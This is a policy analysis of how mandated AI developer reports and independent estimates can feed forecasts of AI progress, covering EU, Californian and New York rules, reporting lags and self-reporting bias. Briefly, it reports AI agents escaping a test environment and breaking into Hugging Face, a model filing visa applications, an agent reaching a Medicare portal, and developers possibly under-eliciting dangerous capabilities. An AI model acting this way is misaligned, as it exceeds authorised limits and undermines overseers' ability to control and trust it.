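# Mandatory AI developer reports and independent estimates as inputs to forecasting

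## What developers must report, and what a forecaster needs to know

A mandated report is information that the law requires an AI developer to publish or give to a government about its models, tests or incidents. An independent estimate is an outsider's figure for a trend in AI, based on public data, testing or observation. Forecasters of the pace of AI development can now use both, though mandated reports are new. The European Union's duties for makers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). *United States*, a survey of the American rules by Tam, a lawyer, gives dates of January 2026 for California's law, January 2027 for New York's and 2028 for the first yearly audits in Illinois.

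A few firms keep private much of what a forecaster wants to know. Four quantities matter most: how much computing goes into training the largest models, what those models can do, how much money the firms spend, and how much of the research for the next model is already done by AI systems. For each, the forecaster needs the present level and the rate of growth. An error in the level shifts the whole forecast by a fixed factor, while an error in the growth rate compounds over time.

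The new laws are of limited help with this, because legislators wrote them to manage catastrophic risk and most of what they require developers to report is prose. Of the duties in force in December 2026 or due to take effect within weeks, only one expressly requires a developer to record how much computing it used, and the developer gives that figure to a regulator on request.

### Compute, nowcasts and two kinds of error

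Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer spends on training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a language model a standard approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Each token costs roughly two operations per parameter on the way forward through the network, and four more on the way back, when the training algorithm works out how to adjust the parameters. A hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. There is a second route, through the hardware: multiply the number of chips by their speed, by the share of that speed they reach in practice, and by the length of the run. Twenty thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second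 and running at 40% of that for 90 days, perform about 6 × 10^25. Neither calculation needs the developer's cooperation, although both need inputs that the developer may keep to itself.

Regulators set compute triggers, which are fixed amounts of training compute, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, above which a reporting duty applies. The hypothetical model above would cross the European trigger of 10^25 but not the Californian one of 10^26. A crossing shows only that a model is somewhere above the trigger, so a model just over 10^25 looks the same as one fifty times larger. The dates of crossings are more useful because two of them are enough to estimate growth. If the training compute of the world's largest model passed 10^25 on one date and 10^26 thirty months later (an invented interval), it grew by a factor of 10^(12/30), or about 2.5, each year. Forecasters can make this estimate only if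 somebody publishes the dates.

Since data always arrive late, forecasters also need nowcasts. A nowcast estimates the current value of something nobody has measured yet. Economists make them for national output, because the official figure comes out weeks after the quarter ends. The simplest version multiplies the last known figure by the growth expected since. If compute grows fourfold a year and the newest figure is six months old, the nowcast is twice that figure. If the true growth was threefold, the multiplier should have been 1.7, so over half a year a fairly bad guess about growth causes only a modest error. Over two years, the same mistake would produce an estimate of a sixteenfold rise when the true rise was ninefold.

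Errors in the figures themselves come in two kinds, and on a logarithmic scale they simply add:

log(reported) = log(true) + bias + random error

Averaging many reports shrinks random error, which falls on both sides of the truth, but it doesn't remove bias, which pushes all the reports the same way. A bias that is a constant proportion of the total does cancel out of growth rates. Suppose that true compute grows fourfold a year. A firm that always leaves out half of its compute understates the level by a factor of two but still reports the correct growth rate. If a firm counts everything in the first year but leaves out half two years later, it reports eightfold growth instead of sixteenfold, or about 2.8-fold a year instead of four. A forecaster estimating growth should therefore worry less about an odd definition that stays the same than about one that changes between reports without notice.

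### What the European Union collects

The EU's AI Act sorts general-purpose models into two tiers by compute. The lower tier starts at 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate language, a threshold that the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* takes from the Commission's guidelines. Article 51 sets the upper tier, for models "with systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs there once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. According to the Commission, this threshold is meant to capture models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones so far. In 2025, the Commission estimated that reaching it cost tens of millions of euros.

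Under Article 52, a provider (the Act's word for the developer that puts a model on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the upper line, or of learning that it will. The provider can attach arguments that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can designate a model that nobody notified. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the required content as the information "necessary to demonstrate that the relevant requirement has been met". Read strictly, this means proof that the model is above the line, not a precise total, so the Commission is sure to hold only a lower bound and a date. As the two-crossings example showed, dates alone would be useful to a forecaster, but Article 52 does not make the notifications public.

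Article 52(6) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The Commission's page for the article, which carries the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, links to the guidelines on scope but not to a list. Claims on law blogs that the list is out should therefore be checked against the Commission's site before anyone relies on them. A complete list would let forecasters track how many models had crossed 10^25 FLOP and whose they were, but it wouldn't show how far above the threshold any of them lay.

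Article 53 of the EU AI Act contains the only European duty to record training compute. It requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, which under Annex XI must include the computational resources used for training (for example, the number of floating-point operations), the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. These fields are close to ideal for a forecaster. But developers give the documentation to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for general-purpose models, only when the Office asks for it. The public instead gets a summary of the training data, which follows a mandatory template.

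For models in the upper tier, Article 55 adds duties to test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document with three chapters, gives most of the detail. Its Transparency and Copyright chapters concern all providers of general-purpose models, and its Safety and Security chapter only those whose models carry systemic risk. A developer can rely on the Code to show that it complies, but a developer that does not follow the Code must satisfy the Commission by other adequate means. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a copy of the consolidated text, confirms that the Act's confidentiality rules cover any documentation the authorities obtain under Article 55. The evaluation results the authorities obtain this way may be the best capability data any government holds, but a forecaster outside government should plan on never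 seeing them.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold ten times higher. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) by the developer. An outside estimate of the original run alone can therefore fall below the threshold while the legal total exceeds it. The law classes a frontier developer as "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the preceding year.

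Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. A forecaster could plot only the release date. The developer does not have to publish the model's training compute, or even state that it exceeded 10^26 operations.

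Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use to decide that a model has dangerous capabilities. These disclosures give the public some information about progress in capabilities, for example when a developer reports that its new model reached a threshold that the last one did not. But the statute prescribes no test or scale. It lets developers redact trade secrets if they describe what kind of information they removed and why, and it accepts an ordinary system card (the document that many firms publish with a model anyway) as compliance. Its ban on materially false or misleading statements covers catastrophic risk, the management of that risk, and the developer's own framework, so it doesn't cover a loose claim about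 training efficiency unless the claim bears on one of those subjects.

Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. These may be the most valuable documents the law requires for a forecaster, because developers don't have to publish a transparency report for a model they use only in-house. The statute restricts access to officials with a specific need to know and exempts the summaries from California's public records act.

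The same office receives reports of critical safety incidents, and from January 2027 it must publish anonymised and aggregated information about them each year. A yearly count may not track anything useful, because the definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over the model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but a risk is catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get round its controls can count without any injury, but the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". In the best-known AI incident of 2026, agents built by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped a test environment that summer and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. GovAI's *Improving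 Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but that California officials considered the event to be below their mandatory threshold. On that reading, California's count would not include it.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law, with the same 10^26 trigger, revenue threshold and list of contents for the transparency report. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, 2026). Developers send the confidential reports to an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The statute exempts these reports from disclosure under the state's public records law, but from 2028 the office must send the governor and legislature a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. Developers have less time to report incidents than in California, and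 fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

New York adds one requirement of its own. A large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file with the office to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The items the statute lists for this statement are administrative (names, addresses, major owners and contact persons), but the statement must also contain "all the information required by the office". That wording appears to let the office ask for training compute, or for the size of a firm's computing clusters, without new legislation. The statute doesn't require the office to ask, and a figure collected on the form would not automatically become public. Still, of the American provisions, this one is the most likely to lead to a regular series of compute figures, and the form is worth reading when the office issues it.

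Illinois joined the other two states with SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting; the Illinois law differs in requiring a yearly independent audit of compliance. An auditor can check whether a firm ran the tests it claims to have run. That would make the firm's statements more believable, but it would not add to the short list of quantities that firms publish.

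The gap between these laws and a forecaster's needs follows from the laws' purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), written with a group led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains SB 53 as an answer to an evidence dilemma, in which acting early risks entrenching bad rules but waiting leaves society exposed. The law therefore requires companies to disclose evidence about risks and how they manage them, and gives public bodies some means to check it. The Californian legislature's findings also mention a need to "track the frontier of artificial intelligence research", but the reporting fields give the public no measure for doing so.

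### Washington's proposal and Washington's statement

The United States once came close to creating a federal compute register. On 9 September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, proposed that developers of the most powerful models and computing clusters report to the government on their development activities, cybersecurity and red-teaming results (red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model). The bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) mentions a pilot survey earlier that year and presents the rule as a way to keep pace with the technology. The cluster reports were the important part, because an agency that knows who owns how many chips can put an upper limit on every firm's training compute, even if the firm reports nothing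 about its models.

The proposal followed from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. No equivalent reporting duty has replaced it. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a November 2026 commentary in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, states that no federal law or regulation requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government.

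That statement seems to conflict with headlines from October 2026 about a new federal reporting mandate. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public government form. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had just set up, responded that AI companies must disclose and remedy such incidents, and called this a national security obligation. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) relays the Axios report behind the headlines. It describes a statement that the task force gave to Axios, with no enforcement mechanism or penalty. Delo's commentary adds that the task force is not a regulatory body, so a forecaster should treat the "mandate" as an announcement.

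Later events fit that reading. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that within days the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting process, and that three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents. By 12 November, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, Michael was still describing progress towards national standards. Meanwhile, the incentive had changed from penalty to reward. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, citing Bloomberg, reported in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* that task force officials had urged agencies to limit firms' liability for cyber incidents for twelve months to encourage firms to report them.

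The one possibly useful feature of the voluntary practices is a wider definition of an incident. They define a "control incident" as any significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside the firm is harmed, and they define near-misses separately. As Hoefer points out, the visa applications look like a control incident in this sense, though they caused no injury that California's definition would cover. If firms reported on this basis for several years and the agencies published totals, neither of which has happened yet, the series would contain enough events to show a trend.

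The other federal instrument, also voluntary, is the White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the signatories have promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and an independent committee should meet by 31 January 2027 to judge whether they comply. The accord does not require them to notify a regulator.

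### Few numbers, and fewer in public

The binding duties are as follows. California and New York share rows because their requirements are nearly identical.

| Duty | Trigger | What the developer reports | Recipient | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 52: notification | 10^25 FLOP | Information showing that the model meets the trigger | European Commission | No; the Commission owes the public a list of models |
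| EU, Article 53: technical documentation | General-purpose model (guideline: 10^23 FLOP) | Training compute, training time, energy use, design and data | AI Office, on request | No |
| EU, Article 53: training-content summary | Same | Description of training data | Public | Yes |
| EU, Article 55: risk and incident duties | Systemic risk (presumed at 10^25 FLOP) | Serious incidents; evidence of testing and risk reduction | AI Office | No |
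| California and New York: safety framework | 10^26 operations and revenue above $500m | Protocols and capability thresholds | Public | Yes, with redactions |
| California and New York: transparency report | 10^26 operations; risk summaries only above $500m | Release date, languages, outputs, uses; summaries of risk assessments | Public | Yes, with redactions |
| California and New York: internal-use risk summary | 10^26 operations and revenue above $500m | Summary of risk assessments for in-house use | Office of Emergency Services; Department of Financial Services | No |
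| California and New York: critical incident report | 10^26 operations | Date, short description, reasons, link to internal use | Same two agencies | Only in anonymised yearly reports, from 2027 and 2028 |

In five of the eight rows, the information goes only to an authority. Of the three that reach the public, one describes data, one describes procedures, and the third gives a release date and whatever figures the developer chooses to include in its risk summaries. Only one row names training compute, and that information is not public. The notification in the first row probably includes a compute figure in many cases, since that is the easiest way to show that a model crossed a compute threshold, but it also goes to the Commission and not to the public.

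The public rows are also more informative about some of the four quantities than others. They give a forecaster at most a hint about compute, when a firm labels a release as a frontier model under SB 53 and so implies a total above 10^26 operations. They describe capability in prose, sometimes with test scores, but a developer can change the tests from one model to the next, which breaks the series a forecaster would need to estimate a trend.

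None of them reports spending, though one can infer a little from whether a firm's revenue is above or below $500 million. Form S-1, a registration statement that predates any AI law, is a better mandated source of financial data. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to file one with audited accounts, and Anthropic did so in October 2026, according to the caption of the photograph above Hoefer's article. These accounts give dollar amounts by period, under definitions that the firm did not invent. For firms that file, they deserve more weight in a spending forecast than anything the AI statutes produce, but they cannot show how much of a research budget went into any one training run.

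The fourth quantity, AI's share of AI research, has no row in the table, but proposals to report it are moving fastest. Lawmakers have begun to worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a framework that would make firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that a reworked version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would add both disclosure and audits on the subject, though the bill's Republican co-author has not signed on to the changes. Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts,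 2026) lists public reports on new models and registered outside evaluators among the bill's provisions, and notes that it would override some of the state laws on incident reporting and risk disclosure. If such a federal bill passes, some of the state requirements in the table could end before they have produced two years of data.

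## Check when the report arrives

A figure that was exact when a developer wrote it down can mislead a forecaster who reads it a year later. The reporting lag is the time between an event, such as the end of training, and the moment the forecaster can use data about it. If a quantity grows g-fold a year, someone who treats a figure that is L years old as current understates the present value by a factor of

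g^L

| Growth | Two weeks | Three months | Six months | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 1.04 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 5-fold a year | 1.06 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 5 |
| Doubling every four months (8-fold a year) | 1.08 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |

The lag has a simpler effect on forecast dates. If a forecaster uses a stale figure as if it were current to predict when training compute will reach some level, the predicted date will be too late by exactly the lag, L, whatever the growth rate.

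A nowcast removes most of this error. The remaining error is the ratio of true to assumed growth, raised to the power L. If true growth is fivefold a year and the forecaster assumes fourfold, the nowcast is 5% too low after three months and 20% too low after a year. But the correction works only while the trend holds. If growth stops right after the last figure, a forecaster who assumes fivefold growth will overstate the present value by a factor of five by the time the next figure arrives a year later. Lag therefore causes the largest errors around a change in trend, when new data would be most useful.

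### One model's calendar

A hypothetical model helps put the legal deadlines in order. Sixty days before training starts, its developer reserves 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that speed. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so the model passes the European trigger of 10^25 FLOP on the third day of training and the Californian trigger of 10^26 on the 29th. Training ends on day 90 at about 3 × 10^26. Staff start using the model on day 100, the firm releases it on day 210, and outside testers publish their results on day 240.

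The European notification comes first. Article 52, in the European Commission's consolidated text, gives the provider two weeks from when the model meets the trigger or "it becomes known that it will be met". According to the Act's preamble, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, providers can know before training ends that a model will meet the trigger, because training takes considerable planning, including "the upfront allocation of compute resources". The recital also says that early notice helps the AI Office anticipate releases, and that this is most important for open-source models because the rules are harder to enforce once anyone can download the model.

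If the developer of the invented model knew what it was building when it reserved the chips, its notice was due on day −46, more than eight months before release. If it could argue that it knew only when the count passed 10^25, the notice was due by day 17, more than six months before release. Under either reading, the Commission learns of the model well before the public does.

An early notice describes a plan, and the developer may still stop the run, shrink it or start again. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) treats what signatories tell the AI Office about future developments as "subject to change". An analyst inside the Commission who wanted to estimate growth from notifications would have to separate planned crossings from completed ones, and would need developers to confirm afterwards that a run had finished.

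A firm that has signed the Code must also confirm its safety framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It must then give the AI Office unredacted access to the framework within five business days. In the invented case, on the earlier reading, the Office would have the framework about ten days before training began.

American state law requires the report later. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, but its transparency report on the model is due only "before, or concurrently with" deployment. The statute defines deployment as making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, and excludes access given mainly for development or evaluation. The developer could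 therefore give the model to outside testers on day 150 without publishing anything. A preview for a few paying customers appears to count as deployment, so the report would be due by then. The New York State Senate's text has the same definition and deadline.

The developer publishes the transparency report on the day it releases the model. But training ended on day 90, 120 days earlier, and at fivefold yearly growth that gap amounts to a factor of 1.7. A forecaster who enters the model in a dataset under its release date introduces an error of that size. Recording the end of training separately, where someone discloses it or can estimate it, addresses this.

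The only recurring American document between training and release is the quarterly summary of risks from internal use. A developer can change the schedule by informing California's Office of Emergency Services, but in New York the state's office must agree to the change. On a quarterly schedule, an assessment made the day after one summary won't appear in the next for almost three months. If assessments are spread evenly through the quarter, the average delay is six weeks.

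The state may also receive nothing in some quarters, because a developer only has to summarise "any assessment" it has made. Lawyers at the firm Covington note on their blog, Inside Global Tech, that SB 53 does not expressly require developers to assess catastrophic risk. The statute comes close, though, because a large developer must publish how it approaches assessing risk from internal use and then comply with what it published. How often the state receives something new therefore depends largely on how often the developer has promised to assess that risk.

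| Document | Deadline for the developer | When the public can use it |
|---|---|---|
| EU notification | Two weeks after the model meets the trigger, or after the provider learns that it will | No fixed date; at the earliest when the Commission updates its list of models |
| EU safety framework (Code signatories) | Confirm within four weeks of notification and two weeks before release; give the AI Office access within five business days | No fixed date under this measure |
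| California and New York: transparency report | Before or at deployment | Same day |
| California and New York: material change to a safety framework | Publish within 30 days | Same day as publication |
| California and New York: internal-use summary | Every three months, or on another schedule | Exempt from public-records requests |
| California: critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In yearly totals, from January 2027 |
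| New York: critical safety incident | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent danger | In yearly totals, from January 2028 |
| New York: disclosure statement | Before operating in the state; renew every two years or after a material change | No fixed date |

### The authority's lag and the public's

The last two columns of the table can differ by more than a year. On the early reading, the Commission learns that the invented model will cross 10^25 seven weeks before it does, so the Commission's lag is negative. The public learns of the crossing on day 210 at the earliest, nearly seven months after it happens. An adviser to a government with access to these files should therefore weigh mandated reports quite differently from someone who works from published sources.

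The gap is widest for incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report from 1 January 2027, covering the incidents it has reviewed "since the preceding report". If it reviews an incident just after finishing one report, that incident will not appear until the next, a year later. At fivefold yearly growth, the models in use by then may have five times the training compute of the one involved. An outside group that tests a model a month after release is eleven months ahead of such a report. The office must send its report to the legislature and the governor, but the statute sets no date for posting it online, so the public may wait longer. The report covers only incidents and does not draw on the quarterly summaries of internal use, which a forecaster would rather have. California's Attorney General must produce a separate yearly report on disclosures by employees,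 also anonymised.

The public gets one signal fairly quickly. In both states, a large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If a developer rewrites its capability thresholds because its models are approaching them, the public will learn that within a month.

New York's disclosure statement also has a timing problem. Its open-ended wording lets the state ask for compute figures, but the developer has to renew it only every two years, and if compute grows fivefold a year, a two-year-old figure is too low by a factor of 25. The developer must also renew it whenever there is "a material change to the information reported". If the office asked for training compute and told developers to treat each new largest run as a material change, the figures would be recent enough to be useful for forecasting. Without that instruction,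 they would be nearly useless.

Early access helps an authority only if someone there reads the files for trends. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter doubted that anyone would. In a statement released with the Code in July 2025, on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they wrote that the AI Office's staff constantly faced urgent deadlines and that nobody had the job of scanning the frontier of AI development. They asked for a foresight unit. Without one, a notification that arrives eight months early could go unused until the model is public.

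### Models that nobody releases

Some models have no release date. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. A dataset built from releases would omit the model, because it has no launch date and outsiders can't test it. If OpenAI never makes it available to customers, SB 53 won't require a transparency report on it. An internal-use summary might cover it if the firm assessed the risk of using it in-house, and the Commission might have received a notification about it. Mandated reports therefore have an advantage over public data for such models, but it benefits officials.

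A dataset can therefore be complete, accurate and updated daily and still sit below the true frontier. If the best in-house model is four months ahead of the best released one and growth is fivefold a year, a dataset of released models understates the frontier by a factor of 1.7. A constant gap doesn't affect the measured growth rate, but a widening gap lowers it. Suppose the delay between training and release grows from four months to ten over one year. The released frontier then advances by only six months' worth of progress, and a forecaster who relies on releases records 2.2-fold growth in a year when true growth was fivefold. When firms hold models back, a forecaster should check the trend against spending or chip counts before concluding that progress has slowed.

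Internal use also matters because it includes AI research done by AI systems. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, cite Anthropic's account of its Mythos model, which staff used widely during the later stages of its development. They note that SB 53 and the EU Code both touch on internal use, and that the Code requires a description of how a model has helped develop other models. But neither specifies which facts the developer must disclose.

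Their proposal would replace these summaries with figures a forecaster could plot. Developers would report scores on a few public benchmarks for machine-learning research and programming, the share of in-house computing used to run internally deployed models, how long those models work without human steering, and the proportion of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews. New scores would be due at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. At fivefold yearly growth, they would be out of date by a factor of at most 1.5. They concede that if competitors saw a developer shift computing towards internal research, they could feel pushed to do the same, and suggest sending the sensitive figures to regulators or to third parties bound by confidentiality. That would again leave the public with summaries. Still, Charnock and colleagues point out that Anthropic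 disclosed detailed benchmark results for Mythos before releasing it, so a firm can choose to shorten the public's lag.

Companies could disclose information even earlier, before a training run starts. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what they could share, including the run's expected start and end dates, its expected compute in FLOP, the expected level of capability, and the location and size of the computing cluster. Belfield argues that the burden would be small because companies already have this information from planning the run. Officials could also check the figures against one another, since compute, duration, the amount of data and expected capability should be roughly proportional, and ask questions if they don't fit together. The main objection is that competitors could infer costs and release dates, and Belfield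 accepts that some of the information may have to go only to governments. Even knowing just the expected end date and compute of the next few runs would let forecasters rely much less on extrapolation.

### Incidents that the developer has not noticed

The incident deadlines of 72 hours and 15 days look short, but neither runs from the incident itself. California counts from discovery. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) counts from a determination that an incident has occurred, or from the moment the developer learns enough for a reasonable belief that one has. The total lag has three parts:

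total lag = time to notice + time to report + time to publish

The law limits the second part and, through the yearly reports, loosely limits the third. It cannot set a deadline for noticing, because a firm cannot report what it does not know about.

In one 2026 case, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access reportedly happened in June, and OpenAI reportedly learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September. On those dates, OpenAI took one to three months to find out and another 10 to 40 days to report, or 72 to 101 days in total. A capability that doubles every four months would grow by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in that time.

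The September report would have met a 15-day limit only if the firm learned of the access on 26 August or later, and it would have missed a 72-hour limit if the firm learned of the access at any time in August. Neither state's rule is likely to have applied, because New York's was not yet in force and California defines an incident narrowly. Even a report filed on the day of discovery would have come at least a month after the access.

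The Code warns that the evidence behind a serious incident is often scattered and "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer becomes aware of it, so it asks signatories to keep track of relevant information before anything goes wrong. A firm with better logs finds incidents sooner and finds more of them, so a rising count can come from better monitoring as well as from riskier models.

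Slow discovery also makes the most recent months in any incident series look quieter than they were. Epidemiologists face the same problem with late case reports and correct for it using past delays. If half of all incidents have surfaced within three months in the past, then ten known incidents from the quarter just ended suggest a true total above 20, since nearly all of that quarter's incidents have had less than three months to surface. This calculation requires the date of each incident and the date of each report. The state offices will have both, since their reporting forms must ask for the date of the incident. But California's yearly report counts incidents by when the office reviewed them, so outsiders probably won't be able to make the correction, and a batch of old incidents could look like a new surge.

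### Forecasts that developers must write

Under the EU Code, a signatory sorts each major risk into tiers of increasing severity. Measure 1.1 requires it to estimate in its framework when it "reasonably" foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The signatory must justify it, with assumptions and uncertainties, and can draw on surveys, aggregate forecasts and estimates produced with other providers. Measure 3.1 also lists forecasts of algorithmic efficiency, compute use, data availability and energy use among the ways to gather background information on a risk.

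These estimates could be the most valuable thing in the European files. The people who write them know the firm's training schedule and the test results of models that nobody outside has seen. The estimates also come with dates and version numbers, since signatories must reassess their frameworks at least every twelve months after a model goes on the market and keep a log of changes. Successive versions would show whether a firm's expected date was moving earlier or later, which is informative even if the date is wrong.

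Outside forecasters cannot rely on seeing the forecasts. The European Commission's official page on the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the signatories, with xAI signed up only to the safety chapter. The page links to the rules of the Signatory Taskforce, a forum that the AI Office chairs, but not to any forecasts. The Taskforce discussed the forecasts in March 2026. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) summarises the July meeting, where the safety discussion covered monitoring after release and clauses that let a firm advance because a competitor has. The summary mentions no follow-up on the forecasts.

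Someone should score these estimates before anyone gives them much weight, but the Code as written makes that hard. A range such as "mid-2027 to late 2028" can't be scored unless the firm attaches a probability to it. The simplest fix is to ask each signatory for the probability that it will pass the next tier by each of a few fixed dates. The AI Office could then use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A firm that gave 70% scores 0.09 if it passes the tier in time and 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25, so a firm that doesn't average below 0.25 over many questions has done no better than that forecaster. Fixed dates also let the Office score firms before every tier has been passed.

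The firm defines the tiers and could rewrite one between the forecast and the outcome, so each forecast has to be judged against the tier as it stood when the firm made the forecast. Someone other than the firm should decide whether a model has passed. That person needs access to unreleased models, because the measure concerns when the developer will "have" such a model, not when it sells one. Developers also control part of the outcome, since they can postpone a training run or the test that would show a model had passed the tier. If scoring doesn't account for such decisions, a firm would get credit for predicting its own schedule.

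Even with all of this in place, evidence would build up slowly. The Code's drafters assumed that the systemic-risk rules would cover 5 to 15 providers. Ten providers making three forecasts each per year would produce 30 a year, and if the firms consult one another or read the same surveys, their errors will be correlated and the 30 forecasts will be only as informative as a much smaller number of independent ones. The AI Office could still protect confidentiality by publishing the average score without revealing any firm's dates, or by releasing each forecast only after its date had passed. Either would let outsiders judge how far to trust developers' forecasts about their own models.

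## Test the report for self-reporting bias

Self-reporting bias is a systematic gap between what a developer reports and what an independent measurement would show. A developer can create this gap by lying, but also by publishing only its better results, testing the model under favorable conditions, defining a quantity in a way that suits the firm, or sincerely misjudging something it has no good way to measure.

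| Error | How it would show | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | Outsiders rerun the test and can't get near the result, or figures that should agree (chips, time, compute) do not | Up for capability; down for compute or risk near a trigger |
| Selective disclosure | A test disappears between reports, or a figure covers one week or one model | Up for capability; down for risk |
| Favourable test conditions | The score drops when someone else runs the test with other software or less computing | Up for capability |
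| Convenient definition | The total changes a lot with what the firm counts | Towards the figure the firm would like to quote |
| Honest misjudgement | A controlled comparison contradicts what people sincerely believed | Up for one's own productivity; otherwise unclear |

Self-reporting bias usually runs in the direction that benefits the firm. High capability scores help sell a model, so errors in them tend to be upward. Near a compute trigger, developers have a reason to underreport. One whose training run used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could avoid the European upper tier by counting slightly less of it. If many developers did this, reported totals would cluster just below the trigger and be sparse just above it, a pattern that tax economists look for around income thresholds. Only the AI Office could run this check, since the totals are not public, and with perhaps 15 providers it would have little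 data.

Tests for dangerous capabilities can also understate what a model can do. A developer that makes only a weak effort to draw out its model's abilities will measure a low score, which keeps the model under a risk threshold. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, gives a possible example. Anthropic had noted that its scores were not directly comparable with those of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The essay's author assumed that Anthropic had done a worse job of drawing out the model's abilities, but allowed that there might be a good reason.

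Low risk also helps sell a model. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test the company built after the Hugging Face break-in to see whether a model goes beyond its authorised target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and Astra in 0%. OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, so a forecaster should wait for someone else to repeat it before treating the drop as a trend.

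### Scores that outsiders can rerun

The best evidence that developers report accurately comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Epoch took one model from each of eight developers and compared its published score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, with Epoch's own measurement. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page lists human scores of 65% for experts with doctorates and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access.

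| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Gap | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
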